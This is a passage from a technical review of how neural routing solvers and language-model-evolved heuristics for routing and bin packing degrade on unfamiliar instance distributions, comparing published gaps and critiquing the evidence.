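Training on clusters removed about 85% of POMO's gap on clusters, so most of that gap was degradation. However, AMDKD beat POMO on only one of the four layouts that were new to it, expansion. R2E-IG used similar experts for expansion and clustered instances, while the experts it used for explosion, grid and implosion were closer to those for uniform instances. This suggests that the wider data helped on expansion because it resembled clusters, and that the other three layouts had little degradation to remove because they resembled uniform points.

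Omni-VRP's gap changes little from uniform to clustered instances, but it is larger than POMO's on every layout except clusters.

The design of the experts seems to matter less than the training data. In shorter training runs, Miao and colleagues found that their way of mixing training layouts contributed most to R2E-IG's results. Replacing standard experts with their improved design lowered the average gap only from 1.19% to 1.16%.

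On 20 TSPLIB instances with 100 to 200 cities, POMO's average gap was 2.38%, AMDKD's 0.96% and R2E-IG's 0.61%. Much of the difference between POMO and R2E-IG comes from one instance, the drilling pattern d198, where POMO's tour was 19.7% too long and R2E-IG's was 2.8% too long. Without d198, their averages are about 1.5% and 0.5%. On 20 CVRPLib instances, the average gap fell proportionally less, from 5.55% for POMO to 3.93% for AMDKD and 3.80% for R2E-IG.

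### How far wider data transfers

The layouts in Yi and colleagues' benchmark differ much more from AMDKD's training data. The published AMDKD version of POMO had no special training on rings or stripes, yet it avoided POMO's very large gaps on them. Its CVRP gap was 1.95% on the two unequal lines (against 50.55% for POMO), 5.06% on the thin ring (against 43.25%), and 1.43% with most customers crowded into one corner (against 12.29%). Yi and colleagues attribute the corner result to corner-heavy training layouts, but Bi and colleagues list only uniform, clustered and mixed ones. Some of the clusters will have been near a corner, however.

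At a vehicle capacity of 250, AMDKD's gap was 11.69% and POMO's was 27.46%. AMDKD's three training layouts differ in where the customers are, which has no obvious connection with the long routes that a high capacity allows. Perhaps training on varied layouts also makes a model less likely to learn rules that work only on the standard instances. The benefit did not extend to changes in demand, since AMDKD did slightly worse than POMO on all five demand patterns.

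Training on varied constraints shows those limits more clearly. Fu Luo's group trained a version of LEHD on a range of capacities, with some added modules. In tests by Yi and colleagues, its gap at a capacity of 250 was 0.82%, compared with 5.60% for the original LEHD. But the gap rose from 0.45% to 1.89% on expansion layouts and from 0.33% to 1.81% on explosion layouts. Fine-tuning on two-line instances likewise helped far more on those instances than on other layouts.

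Training on more varied data is also not enough when the solver is weak. The AMDKD version of the Attention Model had a gap of 12.74% on clustered TSP instances, even though it had trained on clusters. POMO, which had trained only on uniform points, had a gap of 3.89% on the same kind of instance.

### Training against generated opponents

Someone has to choose the layouts for all these methods. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *ASP*, let a second network find them. They set up a game between solvers and generators:

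$$\min_{\sigma_S}\; \max_{\sigma_G}\; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \sigma_S,\; P \sim \sigma_G}\big[\text{gap of } S \text{ on } P\big],$$

where $\sigma_S$ is a mixture of solvers and $\sigma_G$ a mixture of generators. In each round, a new solver trains against the current mixture of generators, and a new generator learns to produce instances on which the current solvers do badly. The method then computes mixtures that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. Each generator is an invertible network that moves uniform points to new positions, which makes it possible to calculate the exact probability of every instance it produces.

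Computing the gap in this objective requires a reference solution for every instance. Chenguang Wang and colleagues note that training can omit the reference to save time. A generator trained without it is rewarded for producing instances with long tours, even if those instances are not difficult for the solver.

ASP also trains on different sizes, from 20 to 100 points in steps of 20. The solver moves to a larger size when it reaches a set quality or stops improving, and until then it trains on the sizes it has already seen. Wang and colleagues tested it on uniform points with random Gaussian shifts added. With ASP, POMO's gap at 100 cities fell from 2.81% to 1.67%, though it rose slightly at 20 and 50 cities. The ASP solver used one set of weights for all three sizes, whereas ordinary POMO had a separate network for each. The Attention Model's gap at 100 cities fell from 53.3% to 5.6%,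 but the ASP version was a larger network.

As a control, POMO was trained on all five sizes using only uniform points. It did about as well as the ASP version on the TSP and slightly worse on the CVRP. For POMO, much of the apparent benefit of generated opponents may therefore come from varying the number of points. Varying the number also varies the spacing between points, so this result is compatible with unfamiliar spacing causing part of the degradation. The Attention Model did badly or failed to train under the same control, so it may need ASP's gradual approach.

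The library results also give little evidence that the generated layouts were the main cause of improvement. On TSPLIB, POMO's average gap fell only from 3.37% to 3.23%. On CVRPLib it fell from 6.10% to 3.32%, but more than half of that reduction comes from four of the 53 instances. These four need so many vehicles that each serves only three or four customers. POMO's gaps on them were 23% to 33%, and the ASP version's were 5% to 7%. POMO is known to do badly with small vehicles even on uniform layouts, so training on shorter routes is a more likely explanation for these gains than training on new layouts.

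### Changing the normalisation

In November 2026, Yi and colleagues tested the opposite hypothesis with MixRoute, which trains only on uniform points and replaces POMO's instance normalisation. The three standard types of normalisation differ in the set of numbers over which they calculate the mean and spread:

| Type | Set of numbers |
|---|---|
| Instance normalisation | One of the 128 embedding numbers, over all points of one instance |
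| Layer normalisation | All 128 numbers of one point |
| Batch normalisation | One of the 128 numbers, over all points of many instances |

Instance normalisation discards information about the layout as a whole. Suppose one embedding feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 at the three points of one map, and 11, 12 and 13 at the three points of another. Instance normalisation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the difference between the maps disappears. Batch normalisation preserves this difference because it applies the same mean and spread to both maps.

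MixNorm, the layer in MixRoute, computes all three versions and combines them separately for each point. If $x_n$ is the embedding of point $n$, $c$ the average embedding of the instance, and $\hat{x}_{k,n}$ the result of normalisation $k$, then

$$g(x_n) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W[x_n; c] + b\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_n = \sum_{k} g_k(x_n)\,\hat{x}_{k,n},$$

$$\mathrm{MixNorm}(x_n) = (1-\alpha)\,x_n + \alpha\,\tilde{x}_n.$$

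The gate $g$ outputs three weights that sum to one. Training fits $W$, $b$ and $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the original embedding to keep. The gate initially gives batch normalisation the largest weight.

The table compares MixRoute with the original POMO and with AMDKD's version of POMO. The averages cover all families of test sets for each problem.

| Test | POMO | AMDKD | MixRoute |
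|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, average | 1.70% | 1.05% | 0.87% |
| TSP, clusters | 3.89% | 1.12% | 2.12% |
| TSP, beta | 1.86% | 0.63% | 0.69% |
| TSP, stripes | 2.99% | 1.35% | 1.14% |
| CVRP, average | 2.83% | 1.41% | 0.72% |
| CVRP, clusters | 3.25% | 2.37% | 1.82% |
| CVRP, beta | 2.95% | 1.83% | 1.11% |
| CVRP, capacity | 8.34% | 5.53% | 3.36% |

Changing the network without adding training layouts removed about half of POMO's average gap on the TSP and three quarters on the CVRP. However, training on several layouts recovered considerably more on TSP clusters and slightly more on the beta layouts. On the CVRP, MixRoute has better averages for these families, but AMDKD did better when most customers were crowded into one corner (1.43% compared with 2.74%) or one cluster (1.73% compared with 2.44%). MixRoute's advantage elsewhere is less surprising because its network is wider than that of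 AMDKD's student.

On seven sets of CVRPLib instances, with sizes up to 1,000, MixNorm reduced POMO's average gap from 11.80% to 7.94%, leaving about two thirds of it. The gap fell on every set. On the CVRPTW, MixNorm worsened results under one kind of shift, raising the gap for unfamiliar window widths from 7.73% to 12.55%.

### Is mixing responsible?

Yi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mixing of normalisations. Their own comparison suggests that getting rid of instance normalisation matters more. These are the average CVRP gaps over the nine layout families, the demand patterns and the capacities:

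| Normalisation | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Instance (original POMO) | 3.17% |
| Layer | 1.76% |
| None | 1.41% |
| Batch | 1.06% |
| Equal mixture of all three | 1.20% |
| MixNorm | 0.88% |

Batch normalisation alone achieves 92% of MixNorm's improvement, and using no normalisation achieves 77%. An equal mixture does worse than batch normalisation alone. The gate may still add something, but its advantage over batch normalisation is only 0.18 points, and part of that could be chance. When Yi and colleagues trained MixRoute four times, its average gap across capacities ranged from 3.36% to 4.05%, compared with 4.19% for batch normalisation. Their main results use the run with the lowest gap.

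The size of POMO's disadvantage is also in some doubt. Yi and colleagues write that all the networks in this comparison had the same training, yet the instance-normalisation figures exactly match those of POMO's published weights in their main tests. The evidence for POMO's collapses therefore still comes from a single set of weights, whereas all four runs of MixRoute avoided the collapse on rings.

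In an appendix to the paper, Yi and colleagues measured how far each encoder layer's average embedding moved from its position on uniform instances when the layout changed. On the test sets where MixRoute had its largest advantage, its average embedding moved by a mean of 3.9 across the layers, while POMO's moved by 0.09. They conclude that POMO's representation barely changes.

The measure cannot support that conclusion. After instance normalisation, each number in the embedding, averaged over the points, equals the same learned constant for every instance, so POMO's shift would be close to zero however much the individual embeddings changed. Across 16 further test sets, the size of MixRoute's shift had a correlation of 0.65 with its improvement over POMO, but Yi and colleagues describe this association as "descriptive rather than causal".

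In the last encoder layer, after the attention step, the gate's weight on instance normalisation fell from 0.21 early in training to 0.05 at the end, while its weight on batch normalisation rose from 0.56 to 0.77. Training on uniform points alone therefore moved the network away from instance normalisation, which POMO uses. The weights also vary with the layout, with statistically significant differences in most comparisons between uniform, ring and stripe instances. On the Gaussian layouts, however, the average weights in the last layer stayed within 13% of their values on uniform instances.

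The collapses on the ring and the two lines disappeared both in AMDKD, which kept POMO's basic design but changed the training data, and in MixRoute, which kept uniform training data but changed the design. These failures therefore seem to require both uniform training and POMO's design, so changing either one is enough to prevent them. On TSP clusters, neither change removes all of the degradation, but the broader training data removes more of it.

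### Local views and rescaled maps

ELG and INViT also keep uniform training data, but change what the network takes as input. ELG adds the scores of two policies. One takes the whole map as input, and the other takes only the nearest unvisited points, described by their distance and direction from the current point. INViT encodes only nearby points and rescales their coordinates at each step, so a dense cluster and a sparse region can produce similar inputs.

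If unfamiliar spacing or position is a cause of degradation, these changes should help, and ELG's results are consistent with that. On clustered TSP instances, its gap was about a third smaller than POMO's in tests by both Yi's and Miao's groups. On the CVRP instances with a crowded corner, its gap was still 5.59%, but less than half of POMO's. Both benchmarks used ELG's published weights, so differences in training could account for some of the gain.

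INViT's stability comes with longer tours on the CVRP too, where its average gap was 8.63%, three times POMO's. INViT also took about 15 minutes on a family of test sets that POMO solved in two seconds. Restricting a solver to rescaled local views may remove information it needs on any layout.

Rescaling the map is simpler and requires no new training. Enlarging a map by the same factor in both directions does not change its optimal tour, so a small group of customers can be spread out to fill the square before the solver starts. This does not help when clusters are already spread over the square, and a single distant customer prevents any enlargement. The thin ring and the two lines also extend across most of the square, so rescaling could hardly have prevented POMO's collapses. Stretching the two directions by different factors would fill the square better, but it changes relative distances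 and possibly the optimal tour.

### Search and adaptation at test time

More search can make degradation very small in absolute terms without changing the network. Miao and colleagues combined R2E-IG with a beam search that keeps several partial tours and judges each candidate by completing it. On 100 cities, the gap fell from 0.171% to 0.059% on uniform instances and from 0.308% to 0.098% on clustered ones. The difference between the layouts shrank from 0.14 to 0.04 percentage points, but the clustered gap was still 1.7 times the uniform one, down from 1.8 times. Solving 1,000 instances took a minute and a half instead of ten seconds.

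The search is a real improvement for a user with time to spare, but it provides little evidence about the cause of degradation, since the network's scores for the first step of a tour are exactly the same with and without it. Some solvers also adjust part of the network to each test instance. Bi and colleagues got their best results by adding one such method, efficient active search, to AMDKD. Those results are no longer zero-shot, and measure how well the solver can recover with extra computation.

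A diffusion solver can also adapt without changing its weights. In *Boosting Cross-problem Generalization in Diffusion-Based Neural Combinatorial Solver via Inference Time Adaptation*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied a solver trained on the TSP to a variant in which the salesman may skip cities for a penalty but must collect enough prizes. At each step, they shifted the solver's probabilities in the direction that improves the new objective. They also repeatedly added noise to the finished solution and had the solver denoise it again. With 20 cities, the gap fell from 19.21% to 4.20%. The method can correct for the new objective because that objective is known exactly. If only the layout of the cities changed, the objective would stay the same, and the correction would mostly act as additional search for shorter tours.

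### The price on uniform instances

Training on more layouts often makes a network worse on uniform points. AMDKD's gap there was twice POMO's in the tests of Miao and colleagues, and the mixed training of Liu and colleagues in 2022 had almost the same effect. These losses are small in absolute terms, about 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, while AMDKD improved by 1.8 points on clusters.

R2E-IG had a slightly smaller gap on uniform instances than POMO even though only part of its training data was uniform, so broader training doesn't have to worsen results on uniform instances. R2E-IG has many more weights than POMO and took nearly twice as long to solve the same instances, so the usual loss on uniform instances may come from training a small network on data that is too varied for its size. Deeper decoders trained only on uniform points also improved results on both uniform and library instances,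 and adversarial fine-tuning often helped as much on uniform instances as on clustered ones. Some of the apparent robustness of these methods may therefore come from better solving in general.

MixNorm seems to perform at least as well as POMO on uniform instances, the layout used in training. Its TSP gap there is 0.54%, compared with 0.88% for POMO, but this difference may overstate the improvement because 0.88% is nearly twice the gap that Kwon and colleagues originally measured for POMO.

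## Heuristics written or applied by language models

Automatic tuning on one kind of instance made LKH worse on another, so degradation does not require a neural network. But tuning only adjusts numbers inside a program people designed. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write whole heuristics. These are ordinary programs, often under 30 lines long, with no trained weights. Researchers keep the ones that score best on a set of training instances. If selecting programs by their score on instances from one generator is enough to cause degradation, these programs should also do badly on unfamiliar instances.

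### Selecting programs by score

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, starts with a program that a person supplies with one function left blank. In each round, the language model receives some of the best versions so far and writes a new one. An evaluator runs the new version on the training instances and adds it to the pool if it does well. The language model stays fixed, so the programs are fitted to the instance generator through the choice of which ones are kept. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a 2024 method, adds a description of each idea in words.

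The usual test problem is online bin packing, where the aim is to fit items of different sizes into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. Items arrive one at a time, and each must be placed before the next one arrives. The *best-fit* rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. If one bin has 45 units of space left and another has 60, an item of size 40 goes into the bin with 45. *First-fit* uses the earliest opened bin with enough room. An evolved rule is a function that scores every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

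Researchers usually report excess bins relative to a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. An optimal packing may need more bins than this bound, so an excess of 2% doesn't mean that a better packing exists.

### Five evolved rules on twelve datasets

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules with five hand-made ones. FunSearch evolved FS1 and FS2 on items with sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and FSW on items with Weibull-distributed sizes averaging about 40. The other two rules, EoH and its code-only variant EoC, were also evolved on Weibull items.

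The evolved rules did well on the distributions used to select them. With 10,000 Weibull items, FSW had an excess of 0.37%, compared with 4.00% for best-fit. On the largest uniform instances, FS1 had an excess of 2.47%, compared with 4.94% for best-fit.

The ranking changed on 6,064 instances from 12 other datasets. Best-fit had the smallest average excess, 5.85%, and won or tied on ten of the datasets. FSW had an average excess of 113% and came last of the ten rules on every dataset. One dataset had Weibull items and a bin capacity of 100, like FSW's training instances, but different distribution parameters. EoC was the best rule there, although it and FSW were both developed on Weibull items. Rules with similar training data therefore behaved differently on new instances, as did routing networks trained on uniform points.

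FS1 was the exception, ranking second overall and performing close to best-fit on most datasets. FS2 ranked only eighth, but it did much better in another experiment, where Sim and colleagues searched for instances that one rule packs better than all the others. The search changed the order of the items but kept their sizes between 20 and 100. FS2 came within 1% of the winner on 28% of the instances it did not win, more than any other rule. An unfamiliar item order seems to harm FS2 less than unfamiliar item sizes.

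Sim and colleagues also retuned the numbers in the evolved programs, which changed the average excess by at most 2.5% of its value. They suggest that the rules are too specialised for any amount of tuning to help. However, they tuned each rule on its original training distribution, so the experiment could not show whether different numbers would suit the other datasets.

### What the evolved programs do

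Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tried to explain why these programs beat best-fit. FS1, the easiest to follow, first looks for a bin that the item would fill to within 7 units of capacity. If there is none, it takes the first bin that would keep more than 21 units free, opening a new one if necessary. It never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units. No training item was smaller than 20, so nearly all such gaps would have stayed empty. The rule therefore relies on the range of item sizes in the training instances.

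This may also explain why FS1 is the exception. Nine of the 12 datasets have bin capacities of 1,000 or more, where gaps of 8 to 21 units are probably rare. FS1 would then make nearly the same choices as first-fit, a hand-made rule that works reasonably well on many kinds of instance.

FSW is much harder to understand. Its score starts from

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(c-b)^2}{s} + \left(\frac{b}{s}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right),$$

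where $s$ is the size of the item, $b$ the space left in the bin and $c$ the bin capacity. The program reverses the sign unless the item fits exactly, then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out its behaviour from the code. They had to compare its choices, item by item, with those of worst-fit, which takes the emptiest open bin. In practice, FSW mostly takes an exact fit if there is one, and otherwise the emptiest open bin that would keep more than about 20 units free. Failing that, it opens a new bin. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code.

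The formula also depends on the unit of measurement. Multiplying all sizes and capacities by ten makes the first term ten times larger but slightly reduces the second. FSW's choices can therefore change even though the packing problem is the same, whereas best-fit would choose as before. Routing networks that take raw coordinates have a similar weakness. This dependence on units can't fully explain FSW's failures, because FSW also came last on Weibull items with the capacity it was developed on.

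Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two thresholds, $a$ and $b$. An item goes into the tightest bin if that leaves a gap of at most $a$. Otherwise a basic rule such as first-fit or worst-fit chooses among the bins that would keep at least $b$ units free. On uniform items, with $a = 5$ and $b = 24$, the rule improved on best-fit by 2.71% and on FS1 by 0.71%. On Weibull items, the best version improved on best-fit by 3.39% and on FSW by 0.12%.

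The simple rule also beat the evolved programs on other uniform and Weibull distributions, and Herrmann and Pallez call it more generalisable. But they chose new thresholds for each distribution and kept the evolved programs unchanged. The retuned rules are in effect specialists, so they make a good baseline for measuring degradation, but they do not show that a simple rule with fixed thresholds would degrade less. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that fixed thresholds suit only one distribution. The rule avoids leaving small gaps, which makes sense only if no small items will arrive to fill them. With a capacity of 100 and $b = 21$, a stream of very small items would leave about 21 units empty in every bin, so the rule would need up to 27% more bins than necessary.

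### A newer model and harder training instances

A newer language model has not removed the problem. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, used GPT-5-mini to evolve rules on five Weibull instances, then tested them on five other distributions. ReEvo and PartEvo are variants of the evolutionary loop, and EoH-S trains on 128 varied instances instead of five similar ones. With 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, the excess was:

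| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 1.72% | 2.80% | 1.91% | 0.30% | 3.01% |
| EoH | 5.18% | 6.31% | 1.32% | 5.30% | 5.77% |
| ReEvo | 5.47% | 6.54% | 0.71% | 3.01% | 3.22% |
| PartEvo | 3.85% | 5.06% | 0.84% | 2.24% | 4.62% |
| EoH-S | 2.32% | 3.01% | 1.33% | 0.44% | 2.04% |
| RAISE | 1.95% | 2.91% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 1.92% |

EoH, ReEvo and PartEvo lose to best-fit on four of the distributions but beat it on lognormal items. Perhaps the lognormal items, like the Weibull ones, include few small sizes.

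RAISE adds a second search to the loop. Every five generations, it looks for a distribution of item sizes, within a set distance of the training instances, on which the current best rule does worst. It adds that case to the training set and scores all the rules again. Averaged over the five distributions, the excess is 4.78% for EoH and 1.67% for RAISE. Both use the same language model and a similar loop, and a rule specialised for each distribution would presumably do at least as well as RAISE, so at least three points of EoH's excess are probably degradation.

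RAISE's lead over best-fit is less secure. Fei Liu and colleagues tried four values for the allowed distance, and two gave a worse average than best-fit. Their main results use the value that did best on these test distributions. The second search also builds its distributions from nine basic shapes, including a uniform and a Gaussian, so two of the five test distributions were not entirely new to the method.

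Other recent methods evolve a set of specialised rules. *EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026) selects rules for how well they jointly cover the training instances. *MOSAIC* (2026) evolves specialist rules together with instances on which one rule beats another. Some of the methods listed in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs* (2026) first divide the instances into groups by their features or by how well different heuristics perform on them. For the TSP, a user can run every heuristic in the set and keep the shortest tour. Online bin packing doesn't allow this, because each placement is final, so the rule has to be chosen before the items arrive.

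### Evolving heuristics for several sizes

*Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents MoH, in which the language model also rewrites the evolutionary loop. The model proposes several search procedures, each of which produces heuristics for several problem sizes, and the procedure with the best heuristics goes on to the next round. For the TSP, the heuristics either choose the next city or guide a local search, and all the language-model methods trained on uniform instances with 20 to 200 cities. The gaps below are for the best of three runs with GPT-4o-mini.

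| Method | 100 cities | 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 24.07% | 25.47% |
| EoH, choosing the next city | 12.97% | 16.39% |
| MoH, choosing the next city | 11.44% | 15.05% |
| EoH, guiding local search | 0.024% | 2.78% |
| MoH, guiding local search | 0.012% | 1.48% |

The gap of the evolved construction rules grows by only about 3.5 points between 100 and 1,000 cities, far less than POMO's. But at 100 cities the rules are worse than random insertion, which has a gap of just under 10%.

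MoH's results at 1,000 cities are not zero-shot, because after training its search procedure runs for ten more rounds on each new task to write a heuristic for it. Only the search procedure carries over to the new size. The same applies when the layout changes. MoH had a gap of 0.291% on uniform instances with 200 cities and 0.268% on clustered ones, but it had written new heuristics for the clustered instances.

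Fei Liu and colleagues tested MoH's published bin-packing rule, without any such adaptation, on the five distributions in the RAISE table. Its average excess was 3.86%, about twice that of best-fit. They count this as a failure of training on several predefined distributions. However, Shi and colleagues had trained their bin-packing rules on two tasks that differed in the number of items, so the result is weak evidence about training on varied distributions.

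A stronger language model did not help MoH on large instances. MoH's average gap over five runs at 1,000 cities was 1.89% with GPT-4o-mini and 2.33% with the reasoning model o1-mini.

### Agents that write whole solvers

In FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues let language models write complete solvers instead of one scoring function. Three methods had 64 rounds each with OpenAI's o4-mini: FunSearch, ReEvo and Self-Refine, which repeatedly revises its best program. Small synthetic development sets determined which program went on to the tests. The primal gaps on the easy and hard test sets were:

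| Problem | FunSearch | Self-Refine | ReEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVRP | 5.27% → 6.52% | 3.86% → 27.50% | 7.16% → 10.01% |
| Maximum independent set | 1.87% → 4.97% | 1.30% → 4.02% | 1.44% → 4.81% |
| Minimum dominating set | 41.83% → 95.21% | 6.19% → 5.71% | 7.52% → 5.81% |
| Capacitated facility location | 7.31% → 7.41% | 27.08% → 24.93% | 12.89% → 12.79% |

FunSearch's gap on the hard CVRP set was 6.52%, slightly smaller than HGS's 6.74%, and Self-Refine's gap on the easy independent set instances was 1.30%, smaller than KaMIS's 1.51%. FunSearch's CVRP program is an iterated local search built from standard components. But on the easy CVRP set its gap was 5.27%, compared with 0.11% for HGS, so it is not a better solver in general.

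Some programs transferred well to larger instances. The development graphs for dominating sets had about 1,000 nodes and the hard test graphs had more than a million, yet Self-Refine and ReEvo had slightly smaller gaps on the hard set than on the easy one. The neural solvers ran out of memory on the same hard graphs. A program made of general search methods apparently need not depend heavily on its development set.

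On the hard TSP set, all three methods had gaps between 32% and 38%. Feng and colleagues attribute such uneven results to language models' inability to judge which algorithms will be effective. The selection process may also have contributed, because the TSP development instances had only 1,000 cities, and a program that becomes far too slow on much larger instances could still have been selected. Without the programs' scores on new instances like those in the development sets, we cannot tell whether the programs degraded or were weak to begin with.

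### A language model that writes the tour

A language model can also produce the solution itself. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 500,000 solved instances per problem. For the TSP, the input text lists each city's coordinates and its two nearest neighbours, and the model writes out the order in which to visit the cities. A short phase of reinforcement learning then rewards valid and short tours. At test time, the model writes eight solutions, and the best valid one is taken as its answer.

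| Problem | Training distribution | Clustered | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 1.07% | 1.41% | 1.23% |
| Orienteering | 1.85% | 1.89% | 2.30% |
| CVRP | 4.53% | 5.12% | 5.04% |

In orienteering, the solver collects as many prizes as it can on a route of limited length. The TSP gap rises by only 0.34 points on clustered instances. Xia Jiang and colleagues take this as proof that their models generalise across distributions.

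A simpler explanation is that the model had already seen clustered cities in training. Its training data included uniform points and two clustered layouts, one with two groups of cities and one with three, while the test layout has seven. AMDKD, a much smaller network that had also trained on clusters, did no worse on clustered instances than on uniform ones. The result for Qwen is therefore no evidence that a language model is less sensitive to its training distribution than a routing network. Fine-tuning Qwen on uniform points alone would test this directly.

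The model did worse on five TSPLIB instances of 51 to 76 cities, even though their sizes were well within its training range. Its average gap on them was about 2.7%, compared with 0.70% on its own test instances with 40 to 60 cities and 1.34% on those with 70 to 100.
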